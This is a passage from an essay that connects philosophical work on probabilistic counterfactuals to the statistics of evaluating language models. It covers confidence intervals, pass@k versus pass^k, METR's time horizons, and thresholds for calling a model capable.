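Dorr (2024) discusses an older theorem of Stalnaker's, which uses a conditional inside another conditional. Consider "if she made the run, or if it were true that the model would answer 57 if she did, then she would make the run and it would answer 57". In Stalnaker's logic this is true exactly when she makes the run and the model answers 57. If the run has an even chance of happening, the sentence has probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The conditional probability of its consequent given its antecedent is 0.45/0.95, or about 0.47. Hardly anyone would say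 such a sentence, but a principle for all conditionals has to cover it.

Santorio's argument in *General Triviality for Counterfactuals* doesn't rely on any assumption about chance. He assumes only that confidence in a counterfactual equals confidence in its "then" part on the supposition that its "if" part is true, plus some plausible principles about "would" and "might". According to one of these principles, which he calls Nonzero, someone who is certain that the model might succeed can't give "it would succeed" a probability of zero.

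From these he derives that "it would fail" and "it might succeed" can't both be true. Suppose they could, and someone learned both. She would be certain that the model might succeed, so Nonzero would require her to have some confidence that it would succeed, even though she knows it would fail. He then shows that "it would fail" must be exactly as probable as "it's false that it might succeed". Supposing the model is run, the probabilities of success and failure add up to 1, so the probability that it would succeed equals the probability that it might. But for the toy model with its scores swapped, the probability that it would succeed should be 0.1, and the probability that it might succeed is surely 1.

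Someone who shares Stefánsson's belief in counterfacts will probably reject Nonzero, since on his reading of "might" the two sentences can both be true. Santorio replies that nobody can hear "it might have landed tails" as compatible with zero probability for "it would have landed tails". This reply seems right in ordinary conversation, where nobody learns a counterfact, but it is less clear what to say about someone who has learned one.

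Schultheis thinks the claim a speaker makes with "it would have answered 57" depends on context, specifically on which part of her knowledge she holds fixed, and that changes as she learns things. Schultheis's replacement principle therefore applies only when the counterfactual and the information belong to the same context, which blocks the third step of her proof. Santorio doubts that this works for counterfactuals, because he thinks people don't interpret them relative to what anyone knows. In *Probabilities of Counterfactuals Are Counterfactual Probabilities* (2025), he proposes instead that the probability of a counterfactual is the chance of its "then" part under the counterfactual supposition of its "if" part. He argues that philosophers have wrongly identified this hypothetical chance with the conditional chance. Leitgeb (2012) distinguishes two degrees of belief in a counterfactual,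 one based on supposition and one based on truth, and argues from his own triviality result that they can't always match.

An evaluator can write "if someone ran it at temperature 1, it would have a 0.9 chance of success" without settling any of this. Schultheis's proof raises a problem only when the "then" part has a chance strictly between 0 and 1. Here the "then" part is itself a statement about chance, and specifying the setup makes it certain. The evaluator without her notes is 50 per cent confident that the model would have had a 0.9 chance at noon. If she learned that this was true, she would rightly become certain that the temperature had been 1.

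### Five ways the figure can be false

Hájek doesn't think that stating a chance guarantees truth. He lists five ways in which a probabilistic conditional can still be false.

The simplest objection is that the figure is wrong. Only one figure is correct, and a real coin doesn't have a chance of exactly ½ of landing heads, because it can land on its edge. He adds that we couldn't write down most exact chances. The toy model's chance is exactly 0.9 only because its two scores differ by ln 9. If they differed by 2.2, the chance would be 1/(1 + e⁻²·²), or about 0.90025. The formula gives that chance exactly, but its decimals never end or repeat. On a long task, an evaluator can only estimate the chance, so a report of exactly 0.9 is almost certainly a little off. A report of "roughly 0.9" or "between 0.88 and 0.92" can be true.

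The "if" part can also be too vague to fix a chance. If someone tossed a coin feebly an inch above the ground, its chance of heads might not be ½, and Hájek suggests the same of a toss by Persi Diaconis, a mathematician and magician. For language models this is the most common problem and the easiest to fix. "If someone asked the model for 23 + 34, it would have a 0.9 chance of getting it right" leaves out the temperature, and the chance is 1 at temperature 0 and 0.75 at temperature 2. It also leaves out the prompt, whose wording may matter more than temperature on harder questions. The evaluator can specify the whole setup or weaken the "then" part. "At any temperature up to 2, it would have at least a 0.75 chance" is true without specifying a temperature.

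Another possibility is that the chance is itself a matter of chance. Hájek worries that this could lead to an endless regress, with a chance that the chance is ½, a chance of that chance, and so on. Something similar happens when a model uses a tool. Suppose its search tool times out one time in ten, and the model has a 0.95 chance of finishing the task with a search result and a 0.3 chance without one. Before the run starts, its chance of finishing is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.885. Once the search has finished or timed out, the chance is 0.95 or 0.3. Both answers are correct at different times, so the evaluator should say which she means. Server load has a similar but smaller effect, because it can slightly change the rounding of a model's scores. In both cases the regress stops after one step if the tool or the load has a definite chance distribution.

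A model's success may not have a chance value. Hájek thinks some events have no chance, not even a chance of zero, and free human actions are among his candidates. This doesn't affect arithmetic problems, but it could affect a model that emails a customer and waits for a reply, or one that reads web pages that people are still editing. If the customer's reply has no chance, neither does the model's success, and any figure for it is false. An evaluator can avoid this by replacing the customer with a fixed script and saying so in the "if" part. The limit on harmful answers also avoids the problem. It covers *any* request of the kinds tested, so it doesn't depend on a chance that a user will send a particular one.

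Finally, the chance may be imprecise. Hájek considers laws of nature that specify only that the chance of an atom's decay lies between ⅓ and ⅔. A language model's arithmetic gives precise probabilities, but the definition of success is often vague. If a strict reader would call 60 per cent of a model's phishing emails convincing and a lenient one 80 per cent, "its chance of writing a convincing email" has no single value. The evaluator can publish the marking rule or report the range.

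Hájek also finds these sentences unnatural, and says that ordinary speakers would find "if I jumped, I would very likely fall" oddly coy. That is a fair point about everyday talk, but it matters little for an evaluator, because readers of a test report expect a number.

### Why "over endless runs" doesn't help

Some people would rather not talk about chances, and would say the toy model's 0.9 just means that 90 per cent of the runs would succeed if someone ran it forever. Philosophers call this view hypothetical frequentism.

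But that sentence is itself a would-counterfactual about chancy events, which the evaluator was trying to avoid. Like the coin tossed forever, the model might fail every time, and on the view in Hájek's manuscript and his 2014 paper, this makes the "would" claim false. His 2025 truth condition is more lenient, since it requires only a chance of exactly 1, which the law of large numbers supplies. But the law assumes that each run has a 0.9 chance of success, so it can't explain what that 0.9 chance is.

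The limiting share of successes also depends on the order of the runs. Rearranging an endless series with infinitely many successes and infinitely many failures can give any limiting share. For example, alternating successes and failures gives 50 per cent from the same runs. Servers handle many requests in parallel, so there may be no single correct order. It is also hard to see why a world where a computer runs forever should determine the chance of one run in this world, when the weights and the softmax already do.

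Finite versions are easier to picture but no better. "If someone ran it 1,000 times, exactly 900 runs would succeed" has only about a 0.04 chance of being true. "Between 880 and 920 would succeed" has a chance of about 0.97, so it is false on Hájek's view. On any view, it is informative only because of the underlying chance.

(The claim about endless runs is true in one special case. The tiny generator with 100 states visits each state once before it repeats. If the toy model kept drawing from it, exactly 90 of every 100 answers would be right. But that is a fact about the generator's arithmetic.)

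Hájek holds that frequencies are evidence for chances without being the same thing. An evaluator who counts successes is using them as evidence.

### Estimating the chance

If the answer is a single token and the software shows the token probabilities, an evaluator can read the chance of success directly. For longer answers, she has to run the model many times, each with a fresh draw, and estimate the chance from the share of runs that succeed.

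Suppose a model succeeds in nine of ten runs. The natural estimate of its chance of success is 0.9, but other chances could easily produce the same result. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.56 to about 0.998. If the chance were at the lower end, nine or more successes would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time. If it were at the upper end, nine or fewer would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time. So we can't tell from this result whether the model fails almost half the time or about twice in a thousand runs.

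| Runs | Successes | 95 per cent interval for the success chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.56 to 0.998 |
| 100 | 90 | 0.82 to 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.88 to 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 0.894 to 0.906 |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many runs. The 95 per cent means that if someone used this method on a model, the method would have at least a 0.95 chance of giving an interval that contains the true success chance, whatever that chance is. This is another probabilistic conditional.

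Repeated failures don't show that a model's chance of success is zero. If a model fails all ten runs, its success chance could still be as high as about 0.26, because a model with that chance would fail ten times in a row 5 per cent of the time. This limit falls to about 0.03 after 100 failures and 0.003 after 1,000. In general, it is roughly three divided by the number of runs. To support "below one in a million" by sampling alone, an evaluator would need about three million runs with no harmful answers.

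The evaluator can also turn her results into confidence about the next run. If she started by treating every success chance as equally likely, nine successes in ten runs would make her 10/12, or about 83 per cent, confident that the next run will succeed. This is lower than 0.9 because she is averaging over all the chances that could have produced her results. After 900 successes in 1,000 runs, her confidence would be 901/1,002, or 89.9 per cent. So she has two figures to report, an interval for the model's chance and her confidence in the next answer. They become almost the same only after many runs.

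Most tests use many questions, and the choice of questions adds a second source of error. Two models might each score 50 per cent on average on a test of 100 questions, where model A has a 0.5 chance of getting each question right and model B always gets the same half right and the other half wrong. If the evaluator repeats the test with the same questions, A's score will typically move by about five points and B's won't move at all. If she draws 100 new questions from the same large pool, B's score will typically move by about five points too, since B may get more or fewer of the questions it can answer.

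With n questions and k runs of each, the variance of the average score over new sets of questions is

(V + W / k) / n

where V is the variance of the success chance across questions, and W is the average of p(1 − p), the variance that comes from sampling on each question. For model A, V is 0 and W is 0.25. For model B it is the other way round. Running each question ten times cuts A's typical error from 5 points to about 1.6, but it leaves B's at 5. An evaluator who treated the 1,000 answers as 1,000 independent trials would report 1.6 points for both, and for B this would make the error look about a third of its real size.

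The right error bar therefore depends on the "if" part of the claim. If the claim is about these 100 questions, model B's score has no sampling error, and repeated runs are the right way to reduce A's. If it is about any question of the same kind, the evaluator needs more questions, because rerunning the old ones reduces only the error that comes from sampling the model's answers.

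## How high a chance, and over how many attempts

With enough runs, the evaluator can write that a model would have roughly a 0.9 chance of answering correctly. But a customer who asks whether the model can do a task usually wants a yes or a no, so the evaluator has to decide how high a chance counts as a yes and how many attempts the model gets.

### Choosing a threshold

She could start from what a user gains from a right answer and loses from a wrong one. Suppose a right answer saves a user 10 minutes and a wrong one takes 90 minutes to repair. Over many uses, the model saves time only if 10p is greater than 90(1 − p), so p must be above 0.9. The toy model, with p = 0.9, only breaks even. If another user can spot a wrong answer at a glance and loses just 2 minutes, any p above 2/12, or about 0.17, is enough. In general, the threshold is L / (G + L), where G is the gain from a success and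 L the loss from a failure. The toy model has the same chance of success for both users, so whether it is good enough to count as able to do a user's sums depends partly on the user.

This may be why Harding and Sharadin put no number on "reliably". They also ask that any account of capability treat reliable success as *evidence* of an ability, and more reliable success as stronger evidence. That suggests a gradual scale with no natural cut-off. Their definition, however, makes reliable success part of having the ability, and a yes-or-no definition needs a cut-off.

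It also matters which chance the evaluator compares with the threshold. Suppose a model refuses half the time and gets the sum right in 90 per cent of its attempts. Its success chance is 0.45 per run and 0.9 per attempt, so it meets a threshold of 0.5 only if the evaluator counts per attempt. Harding and Sharadin would use 0.9, because their procedure discards outputs that aren't attempts, but they warn that the result becomes less trustworthy as the evaluator discards more outputs. Someone testing for dangerous skills should probably use 0.9 too, since a user may find a way around the refusals. A customer who wants sums done, however, will get a correct answer in only 45 per cent of runs.

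*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* sets numerical bounds on the success chance, based on how many answers someone can feasibly generate. The lower bound is 3/128, or about 0.023. If a model fails a task in all of 128 samples, its success chance could still be as high as about three divided by the number of samples. Tasks below this bound form the paper's Null Set. The upper bound, δ, is 1/8, or 0.125, so that a user who generates eight answers in parallel can expect at least one correct answer on average. Tasks at or above δ form the Feasible Set.

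Both labels are stronger than the numbers justify. A model with a success chance of exactly 0.125 is not reliable, since it gets no correct answer in eight about 34 per cent of the time. A task with a success chance of 0.02 is in the Null Set, though 128 samples would include at least one success about 92 per cent of the time. The toy model with its scores swapped has a chance of 0.1 and is in neither set. If the paper had assumed ten parallel answers, δ would have been 0.1 and the model would have been in the Feasible Set.

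The paper uses these sets to argue that reinforcement learning, here training that rewards answers a program can check, gives models new capabilities. Its researchers trained models on single steps in invented algebraic systems and tested them on problems of two to five steps. Of the problems a model failed in every sample before training, 22.6 per cent moved into the Feasible Set afterwards, with an average success rate of 0.60. The proposed explanation is that small improvements on each step multiply. A model with a 0.3 chance of getting each of five steps right has a 0.0024 chance of getting all five right, while a model with a 0.7 chance per step has a 0.168 chance.

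That is a large practical gain. Whether it is a new capability depends on how many attempts are allowed, because a model with a 0.0024 chance per attempt would have solved the problem at least once in 1,000 attempts about 91 per cent of the time. People who say this kind of training only brings out what a model could already do and people who say it adds something may disagree partly because they use different thresholds.

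### METR's time horizons

The best-known figures with an explicit threshold come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times in five.

The table gives both figures for three models. The first two rows come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts that relays METR's results, and the third comes from METR's figures of May 2026. METR changed its set of tasks in between, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

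| Model | 50 per cent horizon | 80 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | at least 16 hours | about 3 hours |

The same runs may therefore support both a headline that Claude Mythos Preview can do 16-hour tasks and one that it can do 3-hour tasks. For GPT-5, the horizon at a 50 per cent success threshold is about 5.5 times the horizon at 80 per cent, a gap of roughly two and a half doublings. METR (2026) puts the long-run doubling time at 196 days. At that rate, the gap is equivalent to about 16 months of progress.

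A review of METR's study on the blog emptysqua.re describes how METR gets these numbers. METR first measures how long each task takes people. It paid them extra for speed or success, and an attempt counted as a failure if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. The models then attempted the same tasks with no time limit and a generous token limit.

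METR then fits a curve to the results, assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI model rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. On the usual curve of this kind, the odds of success on a task of length T are (H/T)^β, where H is the 50 per cent horizon and β sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. GPT-5 has odds of 1 to 1 at 137 minutes and 4 to 1 at 25 minutes, so its β is about 0.8. The curve gives it a chance of about 0.23 on a ten-hour task, and a 99 per cent chance only on tasks that take a person about half a minute or less.

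The half-minute figure is an extrapolation, and the straight-line assumption seems to be wrong at that end. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models with a method that lets the line bend. In that analysis, difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and is close to a straight line elsewhere. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. Where difficulty is nearly flat, a slightly stricter threshold can also cut the horizon a great deal, and GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes falls in that range.

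The horizons of the strongest models are also very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR discusses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50 per cent horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has few very long tasks and has often had to guess how long people would take on them, and the best models now succeed on most of its tasks. That helps explain why the figure for Claude Mythos Preview is only a lower limit.

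*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, so the trend is fairly safe. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would move each horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put GPT-5's anywhere from about one hour to more than five. Accounting for the people who failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. People don't always succeed at these tasks either, so a model that succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks may be closer to human performance than it sounds.

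None of this makes a 50 per cent horizon a statement about any single task. The curve is a fit across many tasks of different lengths. GPT-5 might have a 0.5 chance on every task that takes a person 2 hours and 17 minutes, or it might always succeed on half of them and never on the rest. Both would give the same horizon. The horizon supports a conditional like this one:

*If someone picked a task of about this length at random, from tasks like METR's, and gave it to the model, the model would have a 0.5 chance of success.*

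Much of the chance in that sentence may come from picking the task, so a user who already has a task doesn't learn from the sentence whether a second attempt is worth making.

### One success in ten, or ten in ten

Evaluators report two quantities for repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each run has the same success chance p and a fresh draw, then

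pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Each belongs to a probabilistic conditional with the same "if" part, "if someone ran the model k times", but a different "then" part. The table shows how much they differ for ten runs.

| Success chance p | At least one of ten succeeds | All ten succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 6 in a million |
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | almost 1 | 0.35 |
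| 0.99 | almost 1 | 0.90 |

A model with a 0.3 chance of success does very well in the middle column and very badly in the last one. Even a model with a 0.9 chance will probably fail at least once in ten attempts. If a company's system handles 1,000 requests a day, each with a 0.99 chance of success, the company should expect about ten failures a day, and a day without any would be extremely rare.

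These quantities also connect chances to the older wordings "might" and "would." If p is above zero, pass@k approaches 1 as k grows, so "it might succeed" is roughly the claim that someone with unlimited attempts could count on a success. Pass^k stays at 1 for every k only if p is exactly 1, which is what "it would succeed" requires on Hájek's account. An evaluator who picks a particular k sets a standard between "might" and "would."

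Pass@k is the useful figure when someone can recognise a success and failures do little harm. A mathematician who asks for a proof in a formal language can have a program check each attempt and keep the first that passes. A patient who asks about a dose ten times and gets two different answers has no such way to tell which is right.

The check has to be good, particularly when successes are rare. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also 5 per cent of wrong ones, and a user runs the model until the checker accepts something. The accepted answer is right about 90 per cent of the time if p is 0.3, but only about 17 per cent of the time if p is 0.01. More attempts don't help, because each one could also produce a wrong answer that the checker accepts. So a pass@k figure calculated with the official answers can be much higher than the success rate a user could achieve without them.

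A user with no checker can take a majority vote, which, like lowering the temperature, makes the answer the model already favours more likely. Voting over three runs of the toy model raises the chance of ending up with 57 from 0.9 to 0.972. If the two scores are swapped, it lowers that chance from 0.1 to 0.028.

For a network attack, pass@k may be the right measure. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in April 2026 that a model had completed a simulated attack on a computer network in three of ten attempts. If its chance of success per attempt is 0.3, an attacker who can keep trying needs a little over three attempts on average, and a defender has about a 3 per cent chance of stopping ten attempts in a row. In a real network, though, a failed attempt might alert the defenders, who could then lock the attacker out. In that case only the first attempt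 counts, and the relevant figure is 0.3.

Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of the success rate. The 95 per cent interval for three successes in ten runs is about 0.07 to 0.65. If the true rate were 0.07, another ten attempts would include at least one success only about half the time.

A large k can also reward luck. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, tested a partly trained model on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. With one attempt per problem, it scored close to zero on the 2025 problems. With 128 attempts, it solved 6.67 per cent of them at least once. But every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have about a 12 per cent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 128 attempts, which is higher than the model's score. After extra training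 aimed at its weak points, the model reached 26.67 per cent, which beats random guessing, but by much less than it beats zero.

A benchmark whose answers are easy to get right by chance needs a control, such as the score a blind guesser would get with the same number of attempts. Harding and Sharadin's worry about coincidence seems a little remote when a model answers a question once, but it becomes a practical problem when the model answers 128 times.

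### When attempts aren't independent

The two formulas assume that one run's failure doesn't make another's more likely. This is a good assumption for separate runs with the same prompt and fresh draws, but often not for agents (models that work through a task with tools such as a browser or a code editor), because several runs may use the same tool at the same time.

The model whose search tool times out one time in ten had an overall chance of success of 0.885 (0.95 with a search result and 0.3 without one). The table compares what happens when the tool fails independently in each run with what happens when an outage affects either all of the runs or none.

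| | Separate timeouts | Shared outage |
|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 0.885 | 0.885 |
| At least one of two succeeds | 0.987 | 0.949 |
| All ten succeed | 0.29 | 0.54 |

A single run looks the same in both cases. With a shared outage, retrying immediately helps less, because the second attempt tends to fail for the same reason as the first. But ten successes in a row are more likely, because the shared tools are usually working. An evaluator who runs all her tests in one afternoon may see a perfect record and overestimate the system's reliability. She would do better to spread the runs over several days and to state in the "if" part whether the attempts share their tools.

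### The same average from different tasks

Models A and B both averaged 50 per cent on their test, but A had a 0.5 chance of getting each question right, while B always got the same half right. Repeated attempts at each question show the difference. In the table, A is in the first row, B is in the last, and a third model is between them.

| Success chances on the test | Average score | Tasks solved at least once in ten runs | Tasks solved in all ten runs |
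|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on every task | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 on a quarter, 0.5 on half, 0 on a quarter | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 1 on half, 0 on half | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Retrying helps a lot with the first model but not at all with the last. But the last model is better for someone who needs the same result every time, as long as she can find out in advance which half of the tasks it can do.

The average alone therefore can't be used in the formulas for pass@k and pass^k. Using 0.5 for every task would predict that all three models solve 99.9 per cent of the tasks within ten attempts, which is right for the model in the first row and far too high for the one in the last. Unless every task has the same success chance, a calculation from the average overstates the share of tasks a model will solve at least once in several attempts and understates the share it will solve every time.

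The correct method is to estimate the chance of success for each task, apply the formula to each, and average the results. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* does this with 128 samples per problem, and its predicted pass@k curves closely match the measured ones. The arithmetic more or less guarantees this match when samples are independent, so it mainly confirms that nothing odd is happening in the sampling.

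The same paper uses this to explain a puzzling earlier result, in which reinforcement learning raised models' scores with one attempt but lowered them with many. Suppose that a model has a 0.3 chance on every task before training, and afterwards has a 0.9 chance on half of them and a 0.01 chance on the rest. Its average score with one attempt rises from 30 to about 46 per cent, but the share of tasks it solves at least once in ten attempts falls from 97 to 55 per cent. The trained model is better for a user who needs a good answer on the first attempt and worse for one who can check ten answers, so neither score settles which model is more capable.

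Some definitions of capability nevertheless use the average. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) count a capability as present when a model's average performance, over both questions and prompts, is significantly above some baseline and remains so under small changes in wording. This suits their purpose of transferring skills, such as step-by-step reasoning, from one model to another. In one experiment the transfer raised a small model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 8.0 to 20.1 per cent, which is good evidence that something carried over. But a model can score significantly above the baseline while failing four problems in five, so knowing that the capability is "present" is of little help to a reader who has one particular problem to solve.

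An average can also change for reasons unrelated to the skill. Li and colleagues describe a model whose score on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by 47 per cent during further training. The model often produced the right answer and then kept writing, because a training fault had kept it from learning when to stop. When they fixed the fault, the score rose from about 25 to 66 without any change to the training data. To avoid such confusions, they group test questions by what each one requires, such as the information given, the operation needed and the form of the answer, and look at each group's score.

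Success rates depend heavily on which tasks are grouped together, as OpenAI's internal figures show. *Research acceleration*, an OpenAI update from late 2026, estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the agents still "can't" do two-to-four-hour tasks, but a rise of a few points would change that to "can" without any sudden change in the agents. A breakdown by type of work is more informative. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

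In METR's results, a leading model has a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares these numbers with METR's at the 80 per cent level. It argues that the length of task OpenAI's agents can handle in real research has grown far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, and that the gap is widening. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier.

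That explanation seems plausible, but the two sets of figures also cover different models, and OpenAI estimated the success rates for its own agents on its own work. A horizon can be correct for one set of tasks and still be a poor guide to another, because the "if" part of the conditional specifies the tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's evaluations of public models on skills that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical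 arguments.

Only more attempts could show how small the chance of a useful design is, and a person would have to read each design to judge it. A low chance of success therefore takes up much more human time here than in formal mathematics, where a program can reject a thousand failed proofs while the mathematician does something else.
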